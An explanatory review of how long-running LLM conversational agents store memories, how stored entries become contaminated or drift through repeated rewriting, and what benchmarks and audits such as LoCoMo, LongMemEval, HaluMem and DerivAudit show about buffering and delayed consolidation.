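# Memory contamination and drift in long-running LLM dialogue agents, and whether write isolation and delayed consolidation limit them

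## How a conversational agent keeps memories, and what contamination and drift mean

A conversational agent is a program that uses a large language model to talk with a person, sometimes over months. Many such agents keep notes between sessions, for instance on what the person does for a living or where they plan to move. Memory contamination occurs when bad content gets into these notes, and memory drift occurs when good content changes gradually as the agent keeps rewriting it. One proposed remedy holds new dialogue in a separate buffer and merges it into the long-term notes only after the conversation has moved on to another subject.

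The notes are necessary because a conversation does not change the model. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and developers cannot change these quickly (Hu, Liu and colleagues, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, 2025). Apart from its training, the model has only its context window, the text it processes at one time, which includes the current conversation and whatever else the developer puts there. A new session starts without the text of the previous conversation.

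Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, argue that pasting the entire history into the window each time only delays the problem. The windows they list ran from 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to ten million, but months of conversation can outgrow any of them, and a remark about diet may be surrounded by hours of talk about programming. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, found that GPT-4o answered 61% of questions correctly when given about 115,000 tokens of chat history, compared with 87% when given only the relevant sessions. Newer models probably lose less accuracy, but they still have to process the whole history for every reply, which costs money.

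A conversational agent usually has a memory store, which is text, records or a graph that it keeps outside the model and reads again in later conversations. Some agents also keep the raw record, meaning the unedited words of the conversation, and others discard it.

### One remark, four steps

Suppose a user tells an agent that they will probably move to Lisbon in the spring, then mentions in passing that they are having instant noodles for dinner tonight. A few turns later, the user says the move will be to Porto.

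*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a memory system into extraction, updating, retrieval and question answering. Mem0, which later papers often compare against, illustrates each step.

The first step is extraction. After each exchange, Mem0 gives its backbone (the language model a memory system runs on) the new messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and prompts it to extract the facts worth keeping. For the first remark, the model might return "User is likely to move to Lisbon in the spring" or "User is moving to Lisbon". The model's output also determines whether the noodles get an entry.

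Updating determines what happens to each candidate fact. The system first finds the ten stored entries closest in meaning by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. The backbone then adds a new entry, updates an old one, deletes an old one that the new fact contradicts, or changes nothing. *MemFactory* (2026), a framework for building and training memory systems, uses the same four operations. When the Porto remark arrives, an update correctly replaces Lisbon with Porto, while an addition leaves both destinations in the store. A model might instead change nothing because the store already has an entry about a move to Portugal, in which case the store has no record of Porto.

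Retrieval may come weeks later, when the user asks which neighbourhoods are good for families without naming a city. The system searches the store for entries that resemble the question and copies the best matches into the context window. In the last step, question answering, the model writes its reply from those entries, so if they mention Lisbon, the reply will be about Lisbon. The mistake could be found by checking the raw record, but the system may not have kept it. Three of the nine systems that Wu and colleagues compared in 2024, including ChatGPT, replaced the original words with extracted facts or summaries.

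A write is any step that adds, edits or deletes an entry in the store. In-place rewriting replaces an entry with a new version that the model writes, while an append-only rule lets the agent add entries but never edit them. Consolidation is the broader term for turning recent dialogue into summaries, facts or links in the long-term store. Mem0 consolidates after every exchange, so the Lisbon and Porto remarks lead to separate writes a few minutes apart.

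### Contamination, drift and staleness

Contamination means that false, unsupported, passing or misfiled content enters the long-term store, where the agent treats it as true in later answers. "User has decided to move to Lisbon" is unsupported if the user only called the move likely. "User eats instant noodles for dinner" is contamination if the user was describing a single evening, because the note records it as a habit. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, points out that an agent's decisions affect what it writes to memory, which then affects its later decisions, so "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

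Drift occurs when the agent's rewrites gradually move the stored memories away from what the user said. Suppose the agent first stores the correct entry "User expected to move to Lisbon but will move to Porto in the spring." A later rewrite shortens this to "User is moving to Portugal". After a chat about language lessons, another rewrite changes it to "User lives in Portugal". Each version looks like a reasonable edit of the one before, but the last is false.

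Du describes one route to this, called "summarization drift", in which each round of compression drops details that came up rarely. In Du's example, a user says once, on the first day, never to call the production database directly, and the instruction is gone by the third summary. Other changes keep the detail but alter its status. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) distinguishes temporal drift, a change in when an event supposedly happens, from modality drift, a change in whether the event is planned, uncertain or already real. The change from "moving" to "lives" is modality drift. The loss of "likely" from the Lisbon entry is also modality drift if it happens in a later rewrite, but if it happens at extraction, the entry was contaminated from the start.

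A stale entry was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. "User is likely to move to Lisbon" accurately recorded the user's first remark, and it became stale when the user said Porto. Unlike contamination and drift, which come from writes the agent made, staleness comes from a write it failed to make.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines memory drift as gradual deviation from the ground truth, and proposes to measure it as the distance between the embedding of the current memory and the embedding of an ideal reference record. Two sentences that differ only in the name of a city can have very similar embeddings, so this distance may barely change when a memory changes from Porto to Lisbon. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" to mean that the agent acts on an old version of a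 fact even though the current version is in its context window, which can happen when the memory store is correct.

"Contamination" also has no settled meaning. In *GAM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it for passing noise that an agent merges into stable knowledge, as in the noodles example. They list "semantic drift" among its effects, meaning that the agent runs separate topics together. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) use it for a hallucinated fact, one the model made up or garbled, that is stored and then used as a premise for later reasoning. In their example, Alice graduates in 2012 in the conversation but in 2015 in the stored entry. They measure contamination as the share of stored entries that are wrong when checked against their source.

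*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is about the mixing of different kinds of knowledge: stable facts, single events and rules of behaviour. In a hypothetical example, an agent's memory store records that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, that a friend of the user took it for a headache and felt better, and that the agent should suggest common painkillers for headaches. All three concern the same topic, but if the agent treats them as interchangeable evidence, the friend's good experience and the general rule can crowd out the warning when the user asks about taking ibuprofen.

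These differences mean that contamination rates from these projects cannot be compared directly. For example, the entry "User had instant noodles for dinner on Tuesday" is true and supported by the conversation, so it does not count as contamination in the rate that Zhang and Li compute. Yet GAM is designed to keep such passing details out of long-term knowledge. In MemGuard's scheme, the entry is harmless as long as the system files it as an event.

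Contamination and drift are different from a full context window, which can make a model overlook information, or leave no room for it, although every entry in the store is correct. A false entry of six words does damage in a nearly empty window, and as Zhang and Li observe, even a perfect retriever will retrieve it. Contamination and drift also differ from deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants content in the store, because they arise in ordinary use.

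### The vocabulary of the remedy

Write isolation means sending all new content to a separate buffer, so that turn-by-turn writes cannot alter the long-term store. In the example, the remarks about Lisbon, the noodles and Porto would all go into the buffer, and the long-term store would stay as it was before the conversation.

Delayed consolidation means merging buffered content into the long-term store later and in batches, instead of after every turn. The model would then have both the Lisbon and Porto remarks when it writes the entry about the move.

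A topic boundary is the point in a conversation where the subject changes. An agent can use it as the signal to consolidate memories, for instance when the conversation turns from the move to a tax form.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Much of the evidence on memory systems comes from two benchmarks. LoCoMo consists of conversations in which two invented people chat about their lives over several months. Language models generated the dialogues from personas and timelines of events, and human annotators checked and edited them. The commonly used set has ten conversations, which average about 600 turns and 26,000 tokens each according to Chhikara and colleagues. Zhang and Li count 19 to 32 sessions per conversation. A current model could read an entire conversation of that length.

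LoCoMo has 1,986 questions. Some ask for a single fact, and others require the agent to combine several facts, work out dates or draw on general knowledge. A fifth group consists of adversarial questions, which the agent should recognise that the conversation does not answer. Many tests omit this group, as *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) does, which leaves 1,540 questions. Chen and colleagues also note that LoCoMo has no explicit memory updates, so it largely does not test corrections such as replacing Lisbon with Porto.

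The traditional score is F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and a reference answer. It became familiar through *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, and it ignores punctuation and articles. Precision P is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the agent's answer. Recall R is the number of shared words divided by the number in the reference. Then

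F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which researchers often multiply by 100. Suppose the reference is "The user is moving to Porto", five words once the article is gone. The answer "The user is moving to Lisbon" shares four of its five words with the reference, so P and R are both 0.8 and the score is 80. The answer "Porto" has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.2, and scores 33. The wrong answer wins easily.

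Chhikara and colleagues make the same criticism, using a wrong month of birth as their example, so they add a second score in which another language model judges whether the answer is correct. Some recent work treats this kind of score as the main result. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), for example, uses a fixed Claude Opus 4.5 judge. LoCoMo scores from different papers may therefore measure different things, and a judge's percentage is not comparable with an F1 score.

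LongMemEval is closer to how people use an assistant, because its histories are chats between a user and an AI. Each of its 500 questions has its own history, which is about 115,000 tokens long in the shorter version and about 1.5 million tokens, over 500 sessions, in the longer one. Wu and colleagues hid the relevant facts in conversations about something else. For example, a user's purchase of a car comes up only in a request for help with car insurance. They then scattered these sessions among unrelated ones, some simulated and some from public collections of chats. The system processes the sessions in order and then receives the question.

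LongMemEval's questions test whether an agent can recall a detail, combine information across sessions, reason about time, notice that a fact has changed, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4o marks each reply right or wrong, and it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. For questions about changed facts, a reply can repeat the old information and still be marked right if it also gives the new answer. An agent whose store lists both Lisbon and Porto can therefore pass. Where a system exposes its search results, LongMemEval can also check whether the system retrieved the right sessions, but not whether the agent's notes on those sessions are accurate.

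Both benchmarks score only the agent's answers, not the contents of its memory store. If an agent wrongly replies "Lisbon", the score is the same whether extraction missed the Porto remark, updating left the old entry in place, retrieval fetched the wrong entry, or the model misread the right one. For this reason, Chen and colleagues built HaluMem, which scores extraction and updating separately. Memory errors are harder to spot when the agent answers every question correctly because none of the questions depend on the faulty entries.

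## Theory: why repeated writing should damage a memory, and what waiting could and could not fix

### Choosing before anyone asks

An agent has to decide what to store before it knows what the user will ask. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, call this the "write-before-query" barrier. In their example, a summariser reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences". The summary is true, but the agent can't use it to tell whether a particular snack is safe. The researchers conclude that no fixed-size summary can hold enough information to answer every question.

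The INDEX problem, a standard problem in computer science that Roughgarden (2015) presents in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, makes this more exact. Alice holds a list of n bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice sends a single message without knowing which bit Bob wants. For Bob to answer reliably, the length of the message must grow in proportion to n, even if he is allowed some errors. The problem becomes trivial if Bob can first tell Alice which bit he wants, because naming a position takes only about log₂ n bits. With a thousand bits, Bob sends ten and Alice replies with one, whereas without his request she must send all thousand to guarantee a right answer. An agent is in Alice's position when it writes a memory and in Bob's when it answers a question weeks later.

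INDEX is a worst case, since the bits are unrelated and Bob may ask for any of them. Conversations repeat themselves, and someone who is moving house will probably ask about the move, so a short summary can work much better than it would for INDEX. The details most at risk are those that seemed unimportant at the time. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists exact values, rejected options, negations, units and timestamps among them. It also cites the data-processing inequality, which implies that compressing a text cannot increase the information it carries about a later answer. If a summary omits the allergy, further processing cannot recover it from that summary alone.

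Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, derive a minimum error rate for any compressed memory:

P(error) ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂|Y|

Here H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who knows the question but not the history. B is the size of the memory in bits, and |Y| is the number of possible answers. If a question asks for 100 independent yes-or-no facts at once and the memory holds 49 bits, the agent must be wrong at least half the time. But the answer to "Which city is the user moving to?" takes only a few bits, and any real memory store is larger than that, so the formula gives no useful limit. The difficulty is knowing which few bits to keep. Colaco and Lahjouji put the extra memory needed when the question isn't known in advance at H(Q), the number of bits needed to identify the question. INDEX shows that the extra memory can be far larger.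 Identifying one of a thousand questions takes about ten bits, but being ready for all of them can take a thousand.

In practice the loss is smaller but still noticeable. Zhu and colleagues' system answered 75.5% of LoCoMo questions correctly from summaries alone and 87.3% from the raw record.

Waiting helps only a little with choosing what to store. After ten turns, a model has evidence of which remarks the conversation came back to, and may leave out a passing mention of instant noodles. It still has to choose without the question that the user will ask in three months. *EMBER* (Li, Banerjee and Che, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a system must choose what source evidence to keep recoverable within a fixed budget before the question arrives.

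### How losses compound

Suppose an agent keeps one summary of everything it knows about a user and rewrites all of it after every turn. Suppose also, for illustration, that each rewrite keeps a given detail, such as the word "likely" in the note about Lisbon, with probability 0.98. After 50 rewrites, the detail survives with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If the agent rewrites the summary every ten turns instead, the same conversation takes five rewrites, and the probability is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90.

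This comparison favors batching because it assumes that a rewrite covering ten turns is as safe as a rewrite covering one. The larger rewrite must fit more new material into the same space, so it may well drop more. If each batched rewrite keeps the detail with probability q, batching helps only when q⁵ is greater than 0.98⁵⁰, or q is above 0.98¹⁰, about 0.82. At q = 0.9, the detail survives all five rewrites with probability 0.59, compared with 0.36 when the memory is rewritten after every turn. At q = 0.8, the probability is 0.33, slightly worse than rewriting after every turn. A batched rewrite can therefore be about nine times as likely to lose the detail as a single-turn rewrite before batching stops helping.

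The calculation also treats all details as equally fragile, which they probably aren't. Suppose that half of them never get lost and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.96. The average loss in the first rewrite is still 2%, but after 50 rewrites 56% of all details remain instead of 36%, and only 13% of the fragile ones do. *When Memories Collide* reports similar unevenness in a related problem, where old memories mislead an agent after its tasks change. A minority of items caused most of the interference.

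Some writes also probably do more harm than others. The first write turns loose conversation into a compact note and may lose far more than later edits to that note. If the first write keeps a detail with probability 0.8 and each later rewrite keeps it with probability 0.995, the detail survives 50 writes with probability 0.63 and five with probability 0.78. Batching still helps, but much less than in the first calculation, because most of the damage happens in the first write, which the agent has to make anyway.

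The rewrites may not be independent either. Once a summary has lost "if the job offer comes through", less of the remaining text supports keeping "likely" in the next rewrite. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which repeated abstraction removes the conditions under which a lesson applies and makes the lesson look more general than it is.

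If each rewrite carries the same independent chance of loss, the damage slows as rewrites accumulate. The first ten of the 50 rewrites reduce the probability of survival by 18 percentage points, and the last ten reduce it by only 8. Colaco and Lahjouji predict instead that errors grow faster than the number of rewrites. Their formula doesn't imply this because it describes a single compressed memory, so the prediction needs the extra assumption that later rewrites do more harm than earlier ones. In their small test, recall was lowest when the agent summarised most often, but that alone doesn't establish that the damage accelerates.

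All of this arithmetic depends on how often the agent rewrites the same text, which may be much less than once per turn. Mem0 edits an entry only when a new fact seems to bear on it, so the Lisbon entry might go unchanged for weeks. Under an append-only rule, the agent never rewrites it. Errors should therefore compound most in a single summary that the agent keeps regenerating, or in entries about subjects that come up often.

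### Going back to the raw record

Losses compound only if the agent writes each version of a note from the previous one. If it writes each version from the raw record instead, only one write separates the user's words from the current note. That write can still omit or distort something, but it doesn't carry over mistakes from earlier versions.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* builds this idea into a proposed framework called Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM). After T updates, the embedding distance that it uses to measure drift is

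δ = 1 − cos(E(M_T), E(K_true)),

where M_T is the current memory, K_true is the ideal reference and E stands for the embedding of each. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, so the drift is then zero. Since nobody has the ideal reference, SSGM uses a ledger, an append-only log of raw observations, as a practical substitute. This makes the measure harder to interpret, because a faithful two-line summary and a log of several months can have quite different embeddings.

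The framework's main theorem compares a memory that the agent only ever updates with one that it also regularly corrects from the ledger. If each update adds at most ε to the drift, T updates add at most T × ε. If the agent corrects the memory every N updates, errors can build up over at most N updates, so the limit is about N × ε plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. With ε = 0.001, 500 updates could produce a drift of 0.5, while correcting every 20 updates would keep the drift to 0.02 plus the leftover error.

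The derivation is simple addition, so the result depends mostly on the assumptions. The theorem assumes that each correction brings the leftover error below a fixed limit, however long the history is. In a real system, a language model would probably do the correcting, and it would have to find the relevant passages in the log without misreading them or inventing anything. The addition also requires ε to be the increase in distance from the truth. If ε is the distance between one version and the next, the sum can be too low, because cosine distances do not simply add. Two changes of 0.01 in the same direction give a total distance of almost 0.04. The paper has no experiments and lists bounded drift as a hypothesis for others to test.

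SSGM favours frequent corrections, while delayed consolidation favours infrequent merges. The two are compatible because a correction goes back to the user's words, whereas a merge may build on an old summary. An agent that keeps the raw record could merge rarely and still check its notes often. An agent that deletes the buffer after each merge also makes fewer lossy writes, but it can no longer check them against what the user said.

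SSGM also includes a gate that rejects any update contradicting a set of protected facts. This would stop some false memories, but an invented detail that contradicts none of them would pass. The gate could also reject true updates, such as the change to Porto if "User is moving to Lisbon" were a protected fact. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* acknowledges the same problem with a user who changes address.

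### What a buffer can catch

A buffer handles corrections differently, by holding new remarks for a while in case the user corrects them. Suppose an agent merges its buffer into the long-term store after every tenth turn, and the user's remark about Lisbon is equally likely to fall on any of the ten. If the user changes the destination to Porto three turns later, both remarks land in the same batch as long as the first came in one of the first seven turns, so the probability is 70%. Buffering also delays storage by an average of 4.5 turns, ranging from nine turns for a remark on the first turn to none for a remark on the tenth.

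With batches of b turns, a correction made d turns after the original statement falls in the same batch with probability (b − d)/b, or zero if d is at least b. A turn waits an average of (b − 1)/2 turns before it is written to memory.

| Turns per batch | Catches a correction 3 turns later | Catches a correction 20 turns later | Average wait in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 70% | 0% | 4.5 |
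| 30 | 90% | 33% | 14.5 |
| 100 | 97% | 80% | 49.5 |

A correction counts as caught here if the model has both remarks in its context when it writes, but it still has to recognise that Porto replaces Lisbon. Merging at topic boundaries might catch more corrections for the same delay, since people often correct themselves while they are still on the subject. But if the user mentions Porto only after moving on to the tax form, the Lisbon entry will already be in the store.

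During the wait, the agent has to read the buffer alongside the long-term store, or it will answer from old information. Reading both may not be enough. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested whether a model uses a correction placed next to an outdated memory. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used the correction only about a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time after 512 revisions had accumulated. It did better on single-fact questions, where having updates in the context raised accuracy by 16.7 points. When an update's wording named the question it answered, the model used it more than nine times out of ten. A long buffer of unmerged conversation could therefore cause problems of its own, especially since people don't phrase their remarks to match future questions.

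A buffer doesn't prevent the model from inventing a false fact when it consolidates. If the model turns "will probably move" into "has decided to move", the error still enters the store, only a few turns later. More context might make such mistakes rarer, but waiting doesn't add a step that checks for them. A buffer also doesn't help when the user changes their mind weeks later, because the old plan is by then in the long-term store and the agent has to find and update it.

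Catching the correction can also do harm. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026) considers two histories with the same current value but different earlier values. A memory that holds only the current value cannot distinguish them, which matters if the user later cancels the latest change. Suppose the Porto plan falls through and the user says they are going back to the original plan. An agent that wrote down Lisbon before it heard about Porto might still have some trace of Lisbon. If it instead saw both remarks in one batch, it may have stored only Porto, and the original plan is then lost unless the raw record survives.

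### Keeping two stores apart

Designers often justify separate stores by analogy with the brain. In the theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995, the hippocampus quickly records particular experiences and the neocortex slowly learns the patterns they share. The two are separate because of catastrophic interference, in which a network that learns something new loses what it knew before, because the same connections hold both. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recounts their argument that the brain avoids this by replaying old experiences mixed in with new ones. According to *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026), the fast store loses nothing but doesn't connect its contents, while the slow store connects them but loses detail.

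A buffer and a long-term text store only loosely resemble this arrangement. The closest match for the neocortex in a language model is the weights, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) compares consolidation to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Rewriting a note does not change the weights. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes improving the material a model can consult from changing the model itself.

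Text also doesn't suffer from catastrophic interference in the original sense, because adding an entry about noodles doesn't change the Lisbon entry. The damage comes when a model rewrites the Lisbon entry. Unlike slow learning, a rewrite can make a large change in a single step, such as replacing "likely to move" with "lives in". Delaying rewrites makes them less frequent but doesn't limit how much each one changes.

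The analogy is also weak on replay. In the theory, the slow store learns from old and new experiences together, but an agent that merges the latest buffer into an existing summary and then deletes the buffer has only a summary of the old ones. If the brain is a good model, it supports keeping the raw record at least as strongly as it supports waiting. *Always-On Agents* adds that these agents may separate facts from events in name only, because both are often the same kind of text entry with different tags. Some designers claim little for the comparison. *Consolidator* (2026), for example, calls its terms for fast and slow memory "an engineering analogy, not a claim of biological equivalence".

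A more direct argument for separation is that it limits which replies an update can affect. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, defines interference as the expected change in an agent's behaviour when its memory is updated. Inhar argues that interference depends on the overlap between what the update changes and what a query retrieves. If an agent updates its notes on the user's diet and then answers a question using only its notes on the user's move, the update should not affect the answer.

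This can be put as a simple inequality. Let D be the largest difference an update could make to a reply. Then

expected interference ≤ D × P(the query retrieves something the update changed).

If only 5% of queries retrieve the notes on diet, an update to those notes can cause at most 5% of the maximum interference. If the agent puts one summary of everything into every prompt, the retrieval probability is 100%, and the inequality no longer limits interference below the maximum.

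The argument requires "routing stability", Inhar's term for the condition that the update does not change which parts of the memory a query retrieves. Many systems could violate this. If an agent retrieves the ten entries most similar to a question, a new entry about a holiday in Portugal can push the entry about the move out of the top ten without changing that entry's text. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes interference that occurs before the agent retrieves the right entry from interference that occurs afterwards. Inhar's condition rules out the first kind by assumption.

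Interference in this sense is also distinct from harm, because replacing Lisbon with Porto should change the agent's replies. A memory that never changed them would be useless. *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (2026) uses a measure closer to harm. It defines an entry's risk as the probability that a query retrieves it multiplied by the probability that it then fails to answer the query. A frequently retrieved entry can therefore have low risk if it usually answers the query.

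Inhar's argument supports dividing a memory into parts more clearly than it supports waiting. If ten turns concern ten different entries, a batched merge changes the same ten entries as separate writes would, but all at once. Waiting reduces the number of changes only when several turns concern the same entry, as with Lisbon and Porto. Write isolation protects the long-term store until the merge, but an agent that reads its whole buffer before every reply can still be misled by anything in it.

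## Audits of single writes: how often a stored memory is wrong at the start

How much a buffer can help depends partly on how often the first write contains an error. Researchers measure this by comparing stored entries with the conversations they came from. Because there are thousands of entries to check, they mostly use other language models as judges.

### HaluMem: planting the facts first

Chen and colleagues made the comparison easier by choosing the facts before they generated the conversations. They start with an invented person who has a job, relationships, a state of health and six to eight preferences. They plan how the person's life changes over ten to twenty years, turn the plan into dated events, and list the facts an agent should store after each one. When a fact replaces an older one, the list keeps both versions. They then generate the dialogue and check that it matches the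 list. Finally, they add questions, each linked to the facts that answer it.

The dialogues also contain traps, in which the assistant says something false about the user that resembles a real memory and the user doesn't correct it. In the Lisbon conversation, for example, the assistant might refer to a sister who is moving too, although the user never mentioned a sister. A good memory system should not store the sister as a memory.

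The standard version, HaluMem-Medium, has 20 users, about 30,000 rounds of dialogue, 14,948 reference facts and 3,467 questions. HaluMem-Long pads these histories with unrelated material until each reaches about a million tokens. Eight human annotators checked 700 sessions, over half of HaluMem-Medium, and rated their correctness at 95.7%.

After each session, GPT-4o compares what the system stored with the reference facts. To check an update, it looks at the ten stored entries closest to the new fact. It also answers the questions using 20 entries that the system retrieves, then grades its own answers. The figures below are percentages for HaluMem-Medium from the January 2026 revision.

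| System | Reference facts stored | Accuracy of stored entries | False remarks kept out | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 75.2 | 54.7 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
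| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 |

Zep has no extraction scores because it offers no way to list what it stored from a given session.

The planted remarks measure contamination most directly. Mem0 stored 43% of them and MemOS 55%. Memobase stored only 19%, but it also stored few of the real facts, so it may just write less overall.

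The accuracy column is harder to interpret. Entries that matched a reference fact scored between 86% and 92%, so the low overall figures come from the other entries. For Mem0, the published counts imply that the 5,735 entries matching no reference fact averaged only about 14%. Many of these may be made up, but GPT-4o may also have marked down true details because they weren't on the reference list. Mem0's 61% accuracy therefore doesn't mean that 39% of its entries were false.

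Nearly all the updating errors were omissions. Mem0 made 25.5% of the required updates correctly and got fewer than 1% wrong, which suggests that a single update rarely garbles the fact it is meant to change. Chen and colleagues trace most of the omissions to extraction, because a system can't update a fact it never stored. The test checks only for the new fact, so it doesn't show whether the update damages anything else in the store.

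Padding the histories affected the systems very differently. On HaluMem-Long, Mem0 stored only 3.2% of the reference facts. MemOS stored 81.9%, but the accuracy of its entries fell to 43.8%. MemOS had the best results for storing facts, updating them and answering questions. It is also connected to the benchmark. Six of the nine HaluMem authors list the company MemTensor as their affiliation, and the HaluMem project page, as reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, links to MemOS under MemTensor's account.

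The scores have also changed quickly. An earlier summary by Chen and colleagues put every system below 56% on the questions, whereas MemOS reaches 67% in the revision. In *MemReader* (2026), a model built for extraction stored 96.6% of the reference facts and made 94.6% of the updates correctly. MemOS still answered more questions correctly, so storing memories more accurately did not guarantee better answers. Other recent systems were less accurate at updating. The system in *TRUSTMEM* (2026) made 46.8% of updates correctly and missed 48.6%, and the system in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) trailed MemOS at updating on HaluMem-Medium. The 2025 failure rates therefore describe particular systems, and a system that writes memories more accurately can avoid many of the errors.

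### DerivAudit: checking entries against the conversation

HaluMem tests whether an agent stored the facts on a list. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao instead start from what the agent stored. Using a method they call DerivAudit, they took 400 unedited entries from two memory-writing pipelines, half based on LoCoMo conversations and half on HaluMem-Medium, and checked whether the conversation up to that point supported each one.

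Each entry came with citations to the passages the writer had used. Liu and Zhao judged each entry twice, once from the cited passages alone and once with up to 12 more passages found by keyword search in the earlier conversation. They also split each entry into the claims that must all be true for it to be true. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, the job, and the job being the reason for the move.

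Two instances of a language model labeled every part separately, and another model resolved their disagreements without knowing which instance had assigned which label. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample, so the labels are probably good, though models produced most of them.

The citations alone were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo entries and 51.0% of the HaluMem entries. A keyword search of the wider history found the missing evidence for about 60% of these, leaving 17% of all LoCoMo entries and about 21% of all HaluMem entries unsupported. The true shares may be somewhat lower because a keyword search can miss evidence, although the researchers set aside cases where the search had clearly hit its limit.

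Outright contradictions were rare. In a subset of 160 entries, 4 of 631 final labels marked part of an entry as contradicted. Most unsupported entries go beyond what the user said. For example, one HaluMem user, Sharon Brown, aspires to found a sports academy and has a supportive circle of friends. The stored entry describes Brown as already building the academy and the friends as supporting that project.

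In a LoCoMo conversation, Tim is learning the violin and has been playing the piano for about four months. The stored memory entry says he has been learning the violin for about four months. The entry looked fine when checked against only the passages it cites, and the mistake was found only by checking it against more of the conversation history.

Liu and Zhao then tested whether a model could catch such entries before the agent stored them. They used 391 entries with settled labels, 313 supported and 78 unsupported. The table gives the percentage of unsupported entries that each checker let through.

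| Checker | Citations only | Wider history | Wider history, with the parts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85 | 81 | 77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67 | 77 | 59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83 | 90 | 89 |

More history helped the checkers keep good entries. Gemma accepted 58% of the valid entries with incomplete citations when given only the citations, and 96% when given more of the conversation. But Gemma and Llama also accepted more bad entries with more history. Even with the parts listed, the three models accepted between 59% and 89% of the bad entries.

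A controlled test by Liu and Zhao suggests why. When the history contained plausible pieces of a false combination, such as a violin and a period of four months, Qwen accepted between 65% and 88% of the invalid entries, depending on how it was told to check them. When they replaced those pieces with irrelevant passages of the same length, it accepted at most 10%. The checker seems to reject entries whose pieces are missing from the history, but it often accepts entries that combine pieces the history never connects.

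A write-time gate can admit bad memories, but it can also reject good ones when asked to check more carefully. Liu and Zhao left valid entries unchanged but asked the checker to verify four more true statements alongside each one. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 97% to 36%, while Qwen's barely changed. These are fairly small open models, and stronger ones may do better.

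### After the first write

DerivAudit also followed entries through repeated extraction and consolidation. The table gives the percentage of entries with errors in timing (temporal drift) or certainty (modality drift).

| Model and type of drift | At extraction | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, timing | 8.4 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, certainty | 15.8 | 78.1 |
| Qwen, timing | 7.0 | 91.1 |
| Qwen, certainty | 12.0 | 92.6 |

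If four rewrites separate these measurements, each rewrite introduced timing errors into about 24% of the entries that were still accurate for Gemma and 44% for Qwen. That is far more than the 2% loss per rewrite used earlier as an illustration. But the entries under study, the writer's settings and the range of citations also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Liu and Zhao call the trend descriptive for this reason.

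They also compared a distorted memory with a missing one by keeping the surrounding text the same and making a single entry correct, distorted or absent. On questions whose answer the distortion changed, a distorted entry raised the failure rate by 93 percentage points for Gemma, 84 for Qwen and 92 for Llama. On questions that only the entry could answer, removing it raised the failure rate by 99.5, 93 and 95 points, respectively.

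These effects are large partly because the questions were designed to depend on that one entry, and the test had only 39 pairs. The two sets of figures also come from different questions, so they don't show that a missing memory is worse than a distorted one. The two probably also cause different kinds of failure. Each model first had to show that it would usually recognise when a record was absent, so a missing memory often leads the model to say it doesn't know, while a distorted one leads to a wrong answer. A user can respond to "I don't know which city you're moving to" by naming the city, but may not notice that advice is about the wrong one.

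### "I am working" and "I work"

Some entries lose information without becoming false. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user says "I am working at Corvida" and the agent stores "The user works at Corvida". The entry is true, but it no longer indicates that the job may be temporary. A model that reads the entry later has less reason to check whether it is outdated.

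The LAPSE benchmark uses matched pairs. One user says "I am working at Corvida" and the other says "I work at Corvida", with the same date and surrounding conversation. A model writes a note from each. Comparing the notes separates the loss of the temporary form ("am working") from a general tendency to change verbs, which would also turn some "work" statements into "is working".

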